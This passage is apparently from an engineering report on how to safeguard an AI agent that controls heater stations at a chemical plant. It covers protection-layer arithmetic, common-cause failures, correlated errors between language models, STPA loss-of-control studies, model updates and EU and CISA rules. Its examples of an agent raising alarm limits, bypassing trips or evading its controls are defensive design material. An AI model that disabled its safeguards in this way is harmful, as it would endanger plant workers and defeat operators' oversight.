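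Companies usually size crews for single failures, which makes sense when failures are independent. If 20 stations each need one visit a year at random times, three or more will need one on the same day about once a century. Five or more, which is too many for one crew even on a mild night, would need one on the same day less than once in 500,000 years.

That calculation doesn't hold when one agent runs all 20 stations, because a single mistake can lead it to send the same command to every station within a minute. On a mild night, one crew would then save four tanks and lose 16, so its PFD for that event is 0.8 rather than 0.1.

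The gate can prevent part of this by treating the crew as a limited supply. Before releasing a configuration load, it would count the stations that already need a visit or might soon need one, and hold the load if the total would exceed *N*. A rollout to 20 stations would then take several days, which rarely matters. Emergency trips can't be delayed, so for those the company needs either more crews or a way to turn burners down without putting them out.

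### Running the plant without the agent

If the company stops trusting its agent, people have to take over. It is uncertain how well plants could do this, but a recent survey covers the harder case of running without central control systems. In its survey of industrial control security, SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without those systems, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

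Security executives in a separate survey were far more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The 40% who didn't know are still hard to dismiss, because staff at a site that had practised would know.

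Losing an agent is much milder than losing the control system, so the 15% shouldn't be read as the share of plants that could manage without AI. If the heater station's agent is switched off, the remote controller still holds 80 °C. If the controller fails too, someone has to stand at the tank, read a thermometer and adjust the gas by hand. With 12-hour shifts and two people at night, that takes three people a day for one station and 60 for all 20.

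There is little sign that practising recovery is becoming more common. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that 32% of organisations tested their plans for recovering control systems annually and 16% never had. In 2026, according to Hinton, 29% tested at least annually and 16% had never formally tested. A 2023 SANS survey found that 56% had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation, but that question asked about having a plan, so the difference between 56% and 15% doesn't show a decline.

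Recovery also depends on a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay the response or put it at severe risk. Only 58% of the executives' exercise programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, compared with 83% that required office IT security to attend. Hinton cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. If driving and repairs at the heater stations took twice as long, one crew could save two tanks on a mild night and one on a cold night.

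An agent could weaken human protection layers by giving operators less practice. Pilots who rely on an autopilot can lose some of their ability to fly by hand, and operators who supervise reliable automation may lose skills too. Yokogawa's early results at the Fadhili gas plant include a large drop in manual interventions, which is a benefit but also means operators are practising less. It is still unclear how quickly skills fade in a chemical plant run by AI.

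One proposal from AI safety circles would require a company to show, before an AI system runs a chemical unit, that the unit's staff can operate it safely for a set period, such as 72 hours, with the AI switched off. The company would write down what triggers the switch-off, name an operator who can order it without asking anyone, and set a target for how quickly the unit must be stable under human control, perhaps 30 minutes. Afterwards, the AI would return as an adviser before it got control back. This is not established practice, and nobody has shown that such drills would preserve enough skill.

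Some evidence supports involving the people who would do the work. Christopher found that organisations that felt fully prepared for future cyber threats were 66% more likely to include field technicians in exercises. But the organisations rated their own preparedness, and well-run companies may be both better prepared and more likely to include technicians. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued that keeping infrastructure running through disruption should become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

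For the heater stations, a three-day drill each quarter would be cheap. The company would switch off the agent, leave the safety system armed and see whether operators could run 20 stations from their screens. The company might find that nobody remembers why station 14 runs five degrees warmer than the others. Keeping 60 people trained to turn gas valves by hand would be expensive and probably a waste. A second simple controller at each station would be a better fallback, because it wouldn't need anyone to stay in practice.

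### Whether approval mainly moves the blame

The strongest complaint about human approval is that it stops few bad commands but records who approved them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took the 93% acceptance rate as evidence that human approval isn't a meaningful safety control. This is a commentator's opinion, but the later controlled study supports it for coding.

An accident would make the problem worse. Suppose an operator approves a configuration at 03:10 and the tank's contents have solidified by the afternoon. The log records who approved the configuration and when, but it may not record that the operator had 12 alarms to deal with that hour, or that the agent had described the change as routine. The company can retrain or dismiss the operator without changing the approval process, and the agent's supplier can point out that a person approved the command.

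Approval does have uses that the coding data don't capture. An operator may know something that no instrument shows, such as that a technician has just phoned from the station. Requiring a separate approval for each station also slows the agent down, so it can't send a bad configuration to all 20 in a minute, even if the operator reads none of the requests. But a timer in the gate would slow it down just as well, without an operator who could be blamed for approving the change.

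Accountability is a better argument for approval. Someone should answer for what an agent does to a plant, but that person need not be whoever was on shift. When a relief valve fails, a competent investigator asks who was supposed to test it. When an approval fails, the investigator should ask who decided how many requests each operator would get, what the screen would show and how long they would have. That is normally a manager, who should sign for the approvers' measured miss rate just as they would for the test records of a trip.

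This works only if operators can miss a planted request without being punished. Otherwise they will start refusing anything unfamiliar, including commands the plant needs. If they catch fewer than nine in ten planted requests, the manager should remove the 0.1 from the calculation and reduce the number of requests before considering more training.

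## Shared failures and unsafe combinations of safe commands

In the heater station's injury case, a high-temperature trip with a PFD of 0.005 was enough because the limit check and the operator's response to the alarm each reduced the risk tenfold. If both rely on the same remote controller, a single misreading of the tank can make the check permit a dangerous setpoint and keep the alarm from sounding. The engineer then can't count the operator's response as a separate tenfold reduction, so the trip needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

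The station's equipment hasn't changed, but the company has to buy a much more reliable trip because two of its safeguards can fail together and so count as only one.

According to Bridges and colleagues, two functions in an ordinary control system count separately only if each has its own sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and final devices, such as valves. They may share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. A station with a single controller can't meet that test.

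### The common cause formula

A common cause failure is one fault or error that defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers usually estimate its effect with a fraction *β*, the share of a safeguard's failures that would also disable the others. For two checks that each have a PFD of *p*:

*P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²*

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table uses *p* = 0.1 and assumes that a shared failure disables every check.

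| Share of failures in common | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If half the failures are shared, a second check reduces the risk by about half, and a third barely reduces it further. No number of checks can bring the risk below *βp*.

The same arithmetic applies to the SIL 3 trip. It must survive one hardware fault, so the company fits a second channel with its own sensor, logic and valve. Each channel has a PFD of 0.005 with a yearly test. Multiplying the two gives 0.000025, which looks like SIL 4. Bridges and colleagues describe organisations that get a similarly flattering result by modelling one safety function with two sensors, two valves and shared logic as two independent functions.

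The multiplication is slightly wrong even without shared faults, because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test. Averaging over the year and adding the shared faults gives

*PFD ≈ βλT/2 + (1 − β)²(λT)²/3*

where *λ* is each channel's rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests. With 0.01 faults a year and a *β* of 10%, the PFD is 0.00053, which just misses the target. With a *β* of 5%, it is 0.00028 and the trip passes. Engineers commonly assume between 1% and 10% for similar hardware, so the result depends mostly on a number that few sites have measured.

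Moving the limit check to a separate computer with its own sensors would probably be cheaper. The check and the alarm could then both count as independent protection layers, and the original SIL 2 trip would be enough.

Separate hardware doesn't remove shared human errors. A technician who misunderstands the calibration procedure may set both channels' thermometers wrong. Bridges and colleagues point out that the usual SIL calculation leaves out errors like this. They think mistakes by the same operations and maintenance staff very probably outweigh every other risk once the calculated frequency falls below about once in 10,000 years.

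### What an agent and its safeguards may share

An agent adds some new common causes to the familiar ones. The examples and remedies below are illustrative.

| Shared item | How it could defeat a safeguard at the heater station | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The agent and a reviewing model both overlook the tank level | Use fixed rules for the check |
| Sensors | A stuck level gauge shows a full tank to the agent, the gate and the operator | Give the gate its own gauge, of a different type |
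| Network | One broken link silences the alarm and stops the operator from lowering the setpoint | Let the safety system act locally |
| Instructions | The agent and the reviewer both take a wrong limit from the same manual | Set the check's limit from the equipment's design data |
| Engineer | The person who wrote the agent's tools also wrote the gate's rules, with the same misunderstanding | Have someone else write and test the rules |
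| Write access | The agent raises an alarm limit or bypasses a check, then sends a bad setpoint | Require a key switch at the station for such changes |

Write access is the most dangerous of these because it lets the agent disable a working safeguard, even without intending harm. For example, an agent told to reduce nuisance alarms might reasonably raise a limit that keeps triggering them. The heater station's agent may already have this access, since a new configuration can contain new alarm limits.

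Workplace safety practice suggests trying other controls before adding another language model to review the agent, even though adding one takes an afternoon. The usual order is to eliminate the hazard, substitute something less hazardous, add engineering controls, rely on procedures and training, and finally give people protective equipment.

At the heater station, the company could eliminate one hazard by taking the drain command away from the agent. It could substitute a low flame for some burner trips. The limit check is an engineering control. A written instruction telling the agent to be careful is a procedural control, and so is a reviewer that works from written instructions. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent's model, it is likely to misread those instructions the same way the agent would.

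### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using a model from another company should help, but measurements suggest it helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

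Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed. Today's models are better than those in the study, so a company shouldn't assume that they are also more diverse. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

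These percentages can't be used as *β* in the formula because they describe cases where both models are wrong, while a gate designer needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong when the agent is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers for any two models on each question. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer, divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. The paper reports that an estimate of how differently two models generate their answers helps predict this kind of shared failure.

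A company could run a similar test on its own commands. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each judge 1,000 realistic cases, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about 10 cases, and the score would be 10 out of 190, or 5%. If they are both wrong in 50 cases, the score is 50 out of 150, or 33%. The reviewer's error rate is 10% in both tests, but in the second it misses half of the agent's mistakes, so its PFD as a safeguard against this agent is 0.5.

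Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when they would have answered differently. A model reviewing an agent's commands could therefore approve bad ones and refuse some good ones.

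### When an attack reaches both systems

Ordinary LOPA assumes that the control system and the safety system fail independently. That is reasonable for worn valves and broken sensors if the two systems use separate hardware. But an intruder can reach both systems if they exchange data, as they do in many plants.

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, proposed a version of the calculation that drops this assumption. They consider an intruder who attacks the safety system directly and one who takes over the control system first and then uses the data link to reach the safety system. The chance that the safety system is compromised is

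*P = a + bk − abk*

where *a* is the chance that a direct attack succeeds, *b* is the chance that an attack on the control system succeeds, and *k* is the chance of getting from there to the safety system. The last term avoids counting the same event twice. In the second kind of attack, the intruder already controls the system that might otherwise have limited the damage.

They applied the method to a chemical reactor that could overflow, using a testbed at Qatar University. Ordinary LOPA required a safety function that cut the risk by a factor of 113. With a 0.3% chance of a successful direct attack and a 4.3% chance of an attack crossing the link, the required factor rose to about 500. Both factors fall within SIL 2, so a company that looked only at the SIL would miss the difference.

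More worryingly, better hardware can't help beyond a certain point. In this example, if a direct attack has more than about a 0.7% chance of success, even a safety function that never breaks down misses the target. Tantawy and colleagues chose the attack probabilities for illustration, partly from their own tests, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to estimate them. The figure of 500 therefore isn't one to reuse, but the limit on what reliable hardware can achieve is real.

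An agent that can write to a safety system creates the same problem without an intruder. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the agent sends a dangerous setpoint, the same cause also leads it to bypass the trip. An otherwise perfect trip would then have a PFD of 0.01, twice the maximum the station can have in the original calculation. Removing the agent's write access would lower that figure, but testing the trip more often would not.

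More generally, *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) showed that the response to a fault can create a new path to failure.

### An accident in which everything works

Every example so far involves something broken or tampered with. Accidents can also happen when every part works correctly and every command is within its limits.

Suppose the tank at the heater station is 80% full and its setpoint is 80 °C. The agent transfers product to the second tank until the first is 10% full. An operator could pump the product back, so the transfer is recoverable. The agent then raises the setpoint to 90 °C, which is within the permitted range. The agent could restore the old value in a second.

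The burner fires hard and the temperature climbs. At 90 °C the controller shuts off the gas, exactly as it should, but the hot metal in the heater keeps giving up its heat. The resulting temperature rise is

*ΔT = Q / (mc)*

where *Q* is the heat left in the metal, *m* is the mass of product and *c* is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. If the leftover heat would warm an 80% full tank by 5 °C, it warms a tank with an eighth as much product by 40 °C. The product reaches 130 °C. If it starts coming out of the vent at 125 °C, anyone standing nearby could be burned.

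Neither command would have done this alone. With the tank at 80%, the higher setpoint leads to a peak of 95 °C. With the tank at 10% and the old setpoint, the peak is at most 120 °C.

All the safeguards work, but they don't help. The alarm sounds and the operator lowers the setpoint, but the burner is already off. At 105 °C the trip closes a gas valve that the controller has already closed, so its only effect is that a technician has to drive out and reset the burner. The original injury calculation credited the alarm and the trip on the assumption that cutting the gas would stop the overheating in time. In this sequence it doesn't, so neither counts as a protection layer.

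A setpoint limit that depends on the tank level blocks this sequence if the transfer has finished, but the agent could send the commands in another order. It could raise the setpoint while the tank is full, which the limit allows, and then transfer the product. A transfer check that only looks for room in the second tank would allow this.

The two commands can also overlap. Suppose a transfer starts at 10:00 and lowers the level from 80% to 10% by noon. At 10:30, the tank is still more than 60% full, so the new setpoint passes a rule that allows 90 °C when the level is above 50%. The level drops below 50% about 20 minutes later.

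The agent even has a sensible reason to combine these commands, because warm product is easier to pump.

Forbidding a state, such as a setpoint above 85 °C with the tank less than half full, is simpler than listing forbidden sequences of commands. The list would grow quickly, since six commands make 36 ordered pairs and 7,776 sequences of five, even before accounting for the different states of the tank. Before releasing a transfer or a setpoint change, the gate would work out the level at the end of any transfer in progress and the highest setpoint that would apply. The same rule works whichever command comes first and when the two overlap.

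### Four questions about a transfer

Someone still has to think of the rule. Safety engineers in other industries already use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such hazards. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A plant is safe as long as its controllers, human or automatic, keep it within certain constraints, and an accident can happen if those constraints are missing or unenforced.

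*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis in four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, and finally for reasons each one might happen.

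At the heater station, the control structure would include the operator, the agent, the gate, the remote controller and the tank. It would also show that both the operator and the agent can change the setpoint, which a list of equipment could easily leave out.

STPA asks four questions to find unsafe control actions. The table applies them to the agent's transfer command. The answers are illustrative.

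| Question | Unsafe case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command when it is needed? | A delivery is overfilling the tank and the agent does not start a transfer | Stop deliveries automatically at high level |
| What if someone gives it when it is unsafe? | The agent empties the tank while the setpoint is 90 °C | No transfer below 50% with a setpoint above 85 °C |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The agent lowers the setpoint but starts the transfer before the heater has cooled | Wait until instruments show that the heater is cool |
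| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The agent loses its connection and the pump keeps running | The controller stops the pump at a fixed level |

Only the last of these cases involves a failure, which is a lost connection rather than a broken pump. A gate designer can easily miss the first case, because a gate that only refuses bad commands can't supply a needed command that the agent never sent.

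The analysts then ask why each case might occur. The agent might empty a tank at 90 °C because the operator raised the setpoint and the agent is still using an old reading. It might believe a transfer has already stopped, much as agents in Joo and Kim's South Korean trial believed they had made changes they hadn't. Or its instructions might be to empty the tank by noon, with no mention of temperature. Each cause needs a different fix, and a more reliable valve wouldn't address any of them.

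### What STPA has found about AI

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to work out how people might lose control of a system that contains AI. For example, a controller might underestimate what the AI can do, react too slowly, or refuse to switch it off because the business has come to depend on it. They also describe how controls weaken over time while nothing goes wrong, until a small event exposes several weaknesses at once.

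The study covers a human controlling a process that contains an AI during operation. It leaves out AI systems that act as controllers, groups of agents, and the managers and regulators above the operator. The heater station's agent is a controller, so the study's list covers how an operator might lose control of the agent but doesn't fully cover how the agent might lose control of the tank. The only worked example is an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with ones built on other methods, but they cite an earlier 2025 study by Simon Mylius, which applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

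*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, using public documents. One unsafe action it identified was a command to stop the agent that arrives too late. This can happen even when everyone makes the right decision, because the approval procedure takes too long or a warning sits in a queue. The paper also found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. A plant could check for the same gap by asking who is allowed to take a command away from the agent during the night shift.

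Their most useful finding for LOPA is that safeguards can weaken at the same time because the same pressures drive changes to all of them. People add exceptions, remove warnings that never seem to catch anything, and review more and more requests with the same staff, and each of these changes is reasonable by itself.

Suppose the number of dangerous setpoints at the heater station doubles from two a year to four, and the PFDs of the limit check, the operator and the trip also double. Together, these changes raise the injury frequency sixteenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00016 a year. No single change would look alarming, because a typical LOPA value is uncertain by a factor of ten.

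A related finding is that as a coding agent's work fills a company's software, reviewers increasingly compare its new work with its old work. An alarm that learns from past readings could have the same problem. If the agent has run the tank at 88 °C for a year, the alarm may treat 88 °C as normal.

Carlucci and colleagues say they had no operational data, so they haven't confirmed that any of this happens in practice. Their method for finding drift assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and note that this may have affected which ones they considered.

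### Finding hazards and putting numbers on them

Advocates of STPA criticise methods that treat an accident as a chain of events beginning with a failure. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI loss of control, gives the alternative view that "safety is a system property". Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and event trees for their study because such methods look for a failed part and a clear starting event. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, the flow were too high. Carlucci and colleagues rejected this method too, because it assumes clearly defined sections with a known purpose.

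That objection is weaker in a plant, where the sections and their purposes are usually clear. A good HAZOP team might well ask what happens if the tank level is low, but it would be less likely to ask what happens if an agent raises the setpoint halfway through a transfer that the agent started for a good reason.

Engineers who rely on LOPA can reply, with good reason, that STPA doesn't estimate how often anything happens. A company can't use a list of 50 unsafe control actions to decide whether its trip should be SIL 1 or SIL 3, or which hazard to spend money on first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately give no likelihoods, because the public record couldn't support them. They argue that estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system isn't possible yet, partly because no catastrophic case has occurred. A plant is in a better position because its staff can count an agent's setpoint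 changes, its transfers and the commands the gate blocks.

Giving the two methods different jobs resolves much of this dispute. LOPA was never meant to find hazards. Bridges and colleagues want a team to finish looking for hazards before anyone starts a LOPA, because doing both at once distracts people from thinking of new scenarios. Their example is the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain. Before it happened, most analysts would have expected petrol from an overfilled tank to burn as a pool beside the tank, and a careful calculation for that scenario would have given the wrong answer. Instead there was a series of explosions, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days.

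Disagreement remains about hazards that STPA finds but nobody can count. A company can count how often a transfer overlaps with a high setpoint, but it would struggle to give a frequency for operators gradually trusting the agent more, and a made-up figure would be worse than none. It is better to handle that kind of hazard by limiting how many requests each operator gets and regularly testing which unsafe requests they catch.

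The methods work well in sequence for hazards that can be counted. Suppose STPA has identified transfers at a high setpoint as hazardous, and the logs show that the agent makes 100 transfers a year and that the setpoint is at 90 °C for 5% of the year. If the timing of transfers is unrelated to the setpoint, an average of five transfers a year happen at 90 °C. With a one-in-ten chance that someone is nearby and injured each time, the expected rate is 0.5 injuries a year.

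The alarm and the existing trip get no credit, so a new safeguard would need a PFD of 0.00002, which is SIL 4. Under IEC 61511, companies should avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can. If the agent warms the product before every transfer to make it easier to pump, the true figure is 100 coincidences a year and even SIL 4 isn't enough.

A result like that is a good reason to change the tank. The company could raise the pipe that feeds the transfer pump, so that the pump loses suction once the tank is down to 40% full. The leftover heat would then warm the product by at most 10 °C, so the peak at a setpoint of 90 °C would be 100 °C. No sequence of transfers and permitted setpoints could make the tank vent in this way, whatever mistakes the agent or its reviewer made. The drain could still empty the tank, which is another reason to keep it behind a key switch.

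The engineers should then ask the four STPA questions again, because the change may have created a new hazard. The agent can no longer empty the tank, so if the tank starts leaking, someone will have to drive there and pump out the last 40%.

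## Keeping the classification valid: the IEC 61511 life cycle and current rules on AI

Raising the suction pipe of the heater station's transfer pump might take a day, but it would make the transfer's recovery record, the gate's limits and the operators' instructions wrong, because all three are based on the pump being able to nearly empty the tank. If nobody updates them, the gate will make decisions based on how the tank worked before the change.

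IEC 61511 addresses this problem through a safety life cycle, a sequence of duties that runs from the first hazard study until the company removes the safety system. The first two columns below summarize the main duties in the standard's current text (IEC, 2017). The third illustrates how they could apply to the heater station.

| Duty | What a plant does | Record for a gated agent |
|---|---|---|
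| Hazard analysis | Works out what could go wrong and how badly | Unsafe cases for each command, including combinations |
| Allocation to layers | Decides which safeguards handle each hazard | Credit claimed for the gate, operator, crew and trip |
| Safety requirements specification | Writes down exactly what each safety function must do | Each check's limits and inputs, and what it does if an input is missing |
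| Design | Builds the function to the specification | Code and wiring traced to the specification |
| Validation | Shows that the installed function works | Dangerous commands sent along the real route with the burner isolated |
| Operation and testing | Tests each function on a schedule | Results of gate tests and recovery drills |
| Control of bypasses | Allows a bypass only with other protection in place | Overrides with a reason, a substitute safeguard and an end time |
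| Management of change | Analyses each change before making it | A list of events that trigger a reassessment |
| Audit | Has independent people compare the records with the plant | A sample of commands checked against the equipment |

The duties before and after design deserve as much attention as the design itself. An HSE review of 34 control-system incidents traced 44% mainly to the specification, 21% to changes made after commissioning, and 15% to design and implementation. A company building a gate may be tempted to rush the specification and later changes because code is easy to write and edit.

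IEC 61511 doesn't fit a gate exactly. It doesn't apply to functions below SIL 1, where most gates will probably be. Its programming rules cover the restricted languages common in safety controllers, and it refers anyone using a general-purpose language such as Python to IEC 61508. It also places no direct requirements on individual operators or maintenance workers, so it is little help in judging whether a technician can reach the burner in time.

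The current edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. The pack of the whole series that IEC (2026) published in February still contains this edition. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is closer to changing. Voting on its third edition closed on November 13 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition of IEC 61508 will mention AI, but according to its summary, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* uses the three technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers Class I software, and Class II software with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, which probably includes large language models, although a company could still claim a SIL for the hardware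 that runs it. The previous edition of IEC 61508 came out in 2010, six years before the matching edition of IEC 61511, so plants may wait a while for process-industry rules on AI.

### A register of commands

The recovery record lists who can undo a command and how long they have. A register adds the evidence for each entry and what would make the entry out of date. This example covers loading a configuration.

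| Entry | Evidence | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The timer restores the old configuration within five minutes | Test on a workshop controller with the same firmware | New firmware |
| A control technician can replace the controller within 2 hours 30 minutes of leaving | Unannounced call-out in January | Staff changes, a used spare, a moved key |
| The product stays warm enough to pump for 12 hours | Cooling measured during a planned shutdown | Damaged insulation, a lower setpoint or less product |
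| The agent loads 50 configurations a year, and one in 50 cuts the link | The gate's log | A new model or new instructions |

If an entry has no evidence, the gate should treat the command as harder to undo. For example, it should classify the configuration load as R3 (hard to recover) rather than R1 (restorable) until someone has tested the timer. This gives the company a reason to run the test.

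Recovery drills provide much of the evidence. For the burner trip, the company could leave the burner lit, call out a technician without warning, and time the journey, the search for the key and the walk to the reset button. Relighting carries its own risk, so the technician can practise the reset during a planned shutdown. For a configuration load, an engineer could give a workshop controller a wrong network address and see whether it comes back online.

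A single successful drill is weak evidence of how often recovery works, but a failed drill can reveal a specific problem, such as a spare controller with the wrong connector or a depot that closes at six. HSE's *Discipline guidance* asks major-hazard sites to explain how often they test safety functions and how they chose that interval. A company could do the same for its drills, and might repeat one whenever a qualified technician leaves.

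Overrides need records for a similar reason. Suppose a supervisor bypasses the high-temperature trip for an hour a week to work on its sensor. The trip is then out of action 0.6% of the time, which alone exceeds the PFD of 0.005 that the station needs. A one-hour limit on each bypass wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to add up the hours from the records.

Bridges and colleagues describe a safeguard for relief valves that a gate could copy. The plant can't start until switches confirm that the shut-off valves are open. Similarly, the agent's connection could be made to work only while every check in the gate is active. An engineer who bypassed a check would then also disconnect the agent, and operators would control the station themselves until the check was restored.

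### When the supplier updates the model

If the supplier replaces the language model behind the heater station's agent, many figures in the safety analysis will still describe the old model's behaviour. A maintenance team might see nothing to review, because the tank, the gate and the agent's six commands stay the same.

| Assumption | After the update | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One setpoint change in 500 is dangerous | Lapses | Repeat the trials, including cases with a nearly empty tank |
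| The agent makes 1,000 setpoint changes, 100 transfers and 50 configuration loads a year | Lapses | Count the new model's commands, and how often they overlap |
| The agent stops or asks for help after a refusal | Lapses | Run whole episodes in a simulator, with refusals |
| The agent requests a trip within 18 minutes of a control fault | Lapses | Repeat the simulated faults |
| Operators refuse nine in ten dangerous requests | Doubtful if the new model explains itself differently | Plant new fake requests |
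| The product stays warm enough to pump for 12 hours after a trip | Holds only if the tank stays at 80 °C | See which setpoints the new model prefers |
| The gate's level-dependent limit is correct for every input | Holds | Nothing |
| A technician can relight the burner within 100 minutes of leaving | Holds | Keep to the drill schedule |

The trip rule leaves the agent 18 of the 30 minutes before product starts venting. A new model that reasons more carefully but takes 20 minutes to request a trip could therefore be less safe than the old one.

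The new model could also make recovery harder without sending any dangerous commands, for example by keeping the tank cooler to save gas.

If the new model makes one dangerous setpoint change in 100, the station gets ten a year instead of two. The expected number of injuries rises fivefold, and the trip would need a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.005 to offset this. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* gives a similar example from a conventional plant. The plant had tested its safety system regularly and hadn't changed it since installation, but a change to other equipment increased the demands on it. The required level rose to SIL 3, a hundred times more risk reduction than the existing system provided.

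One way to test an update is a shadow run, in which the new model receives live readings and the gate checks its commands, but only the old model's commands reach the equipment. Twenty stations would produce about 385 setpoint changes a week. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 500 commands is dangerous would take about 1,500 commands with no dangerous ones, or roughly four weeks. But the shadow run won't show how the new model responds to the effects of its own commands, because the old model is controlling the tanks.

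Suppliers can release new models every few weeks, but a plant may spend months reviewing a change to its safety equipment. If a new model came out every four weeks, each shadow run would end just as the next model appeared. If the review took three months, about three newer models would be out by the time the company approved one.

Requiring the supplier by contract to keep the same model version may leave in place a security weakness that a newer version corrects. CISA and its partner agencies recommend regularly updating and validating AI models. They also want operators to control when AI features are on, and suppliers to tell operators if an AI system might give improper advice or act inappropriately.

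A safety margin may be more practical. If the company designs the trip for ten dangerous setpoint changes a year, it only has to show that the new model's rate is below one in 100. That takes 299 clean commands, which 20 stations would produce in less than a week. But with the same equipment, a PFD of 0.001 means testing the trip about every ten weeks instead of once a year, and each extra test could require a visit. A burner too small to overheat the tank would be better still, because no model update could affect that limit.

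The model update should have its own entry in the register. If the company can switch back to the old model in a minute, the software change is easy to undo. If the supplier has retired the old model, the company can't restore it, although it can still turn the agent off. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep a copy of the old version.

Some updates may arrive unannounced, so the company also needs to watch for changes in behaviour. It could give the agent the same 50 test cases every night and investigate if the answers change noticeably. It can also check the gate's log. If a station averages two dangerous setpoints a year, the chance of two or more in a given month is about 1%, so an engineer should reopen the analysis when that happens, even if the supplier says nothing has changed.

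### What authorities say now

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published joint guidance saying that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial control environments, because such models can be unreliable and produce plausible but false information. The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, to keep failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and to test on non-production systems before any trial on live equipment.

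The heater station could follow most of this guidance. Fixed rules in the gate would determine what is safe, and the basic process control system would hold the temperature if the agent failed. Letting the agent make an extra trip request seems compatible with the guidance if the station doesn't depend on it. Letting the agent change setpoints without approval is harder to justify. The agencies advise limiting this rather than forbidding it, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI persistent access to the network, and an agent that sends commands can't fully meet that preference.

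In voluntary guidance, the agencies ask operators to define a "known good state" so that they know when to restore a system from backup. This is close to recoverability, but restoring a controller's settings does not melt material that has solidified in a tank.

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants aren't on that list, though some of their equipment may come under the Act through EU product law.

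In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only for automation or better performance doesn't have a safety function.

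The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that performance software is exempt from the high-risk duties only if its failure poses no health or safety risk. The heater station's agent has the job of running the heater efficiently, but it could injure someone by overheating a tank, so it doesn't clearly meet that condition. If the same agent ran a district heating plant, the company should assume that the high-risk duties may apply.

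High-risk systems in service before the deadline are mostly exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, but a company that replaces one should be prepared to explain why it doesn't.

The Act comes closest to addressing recoverability in its rule on human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it in a safe state and to override or reverse its output, although reversing an output may not undo its effects.

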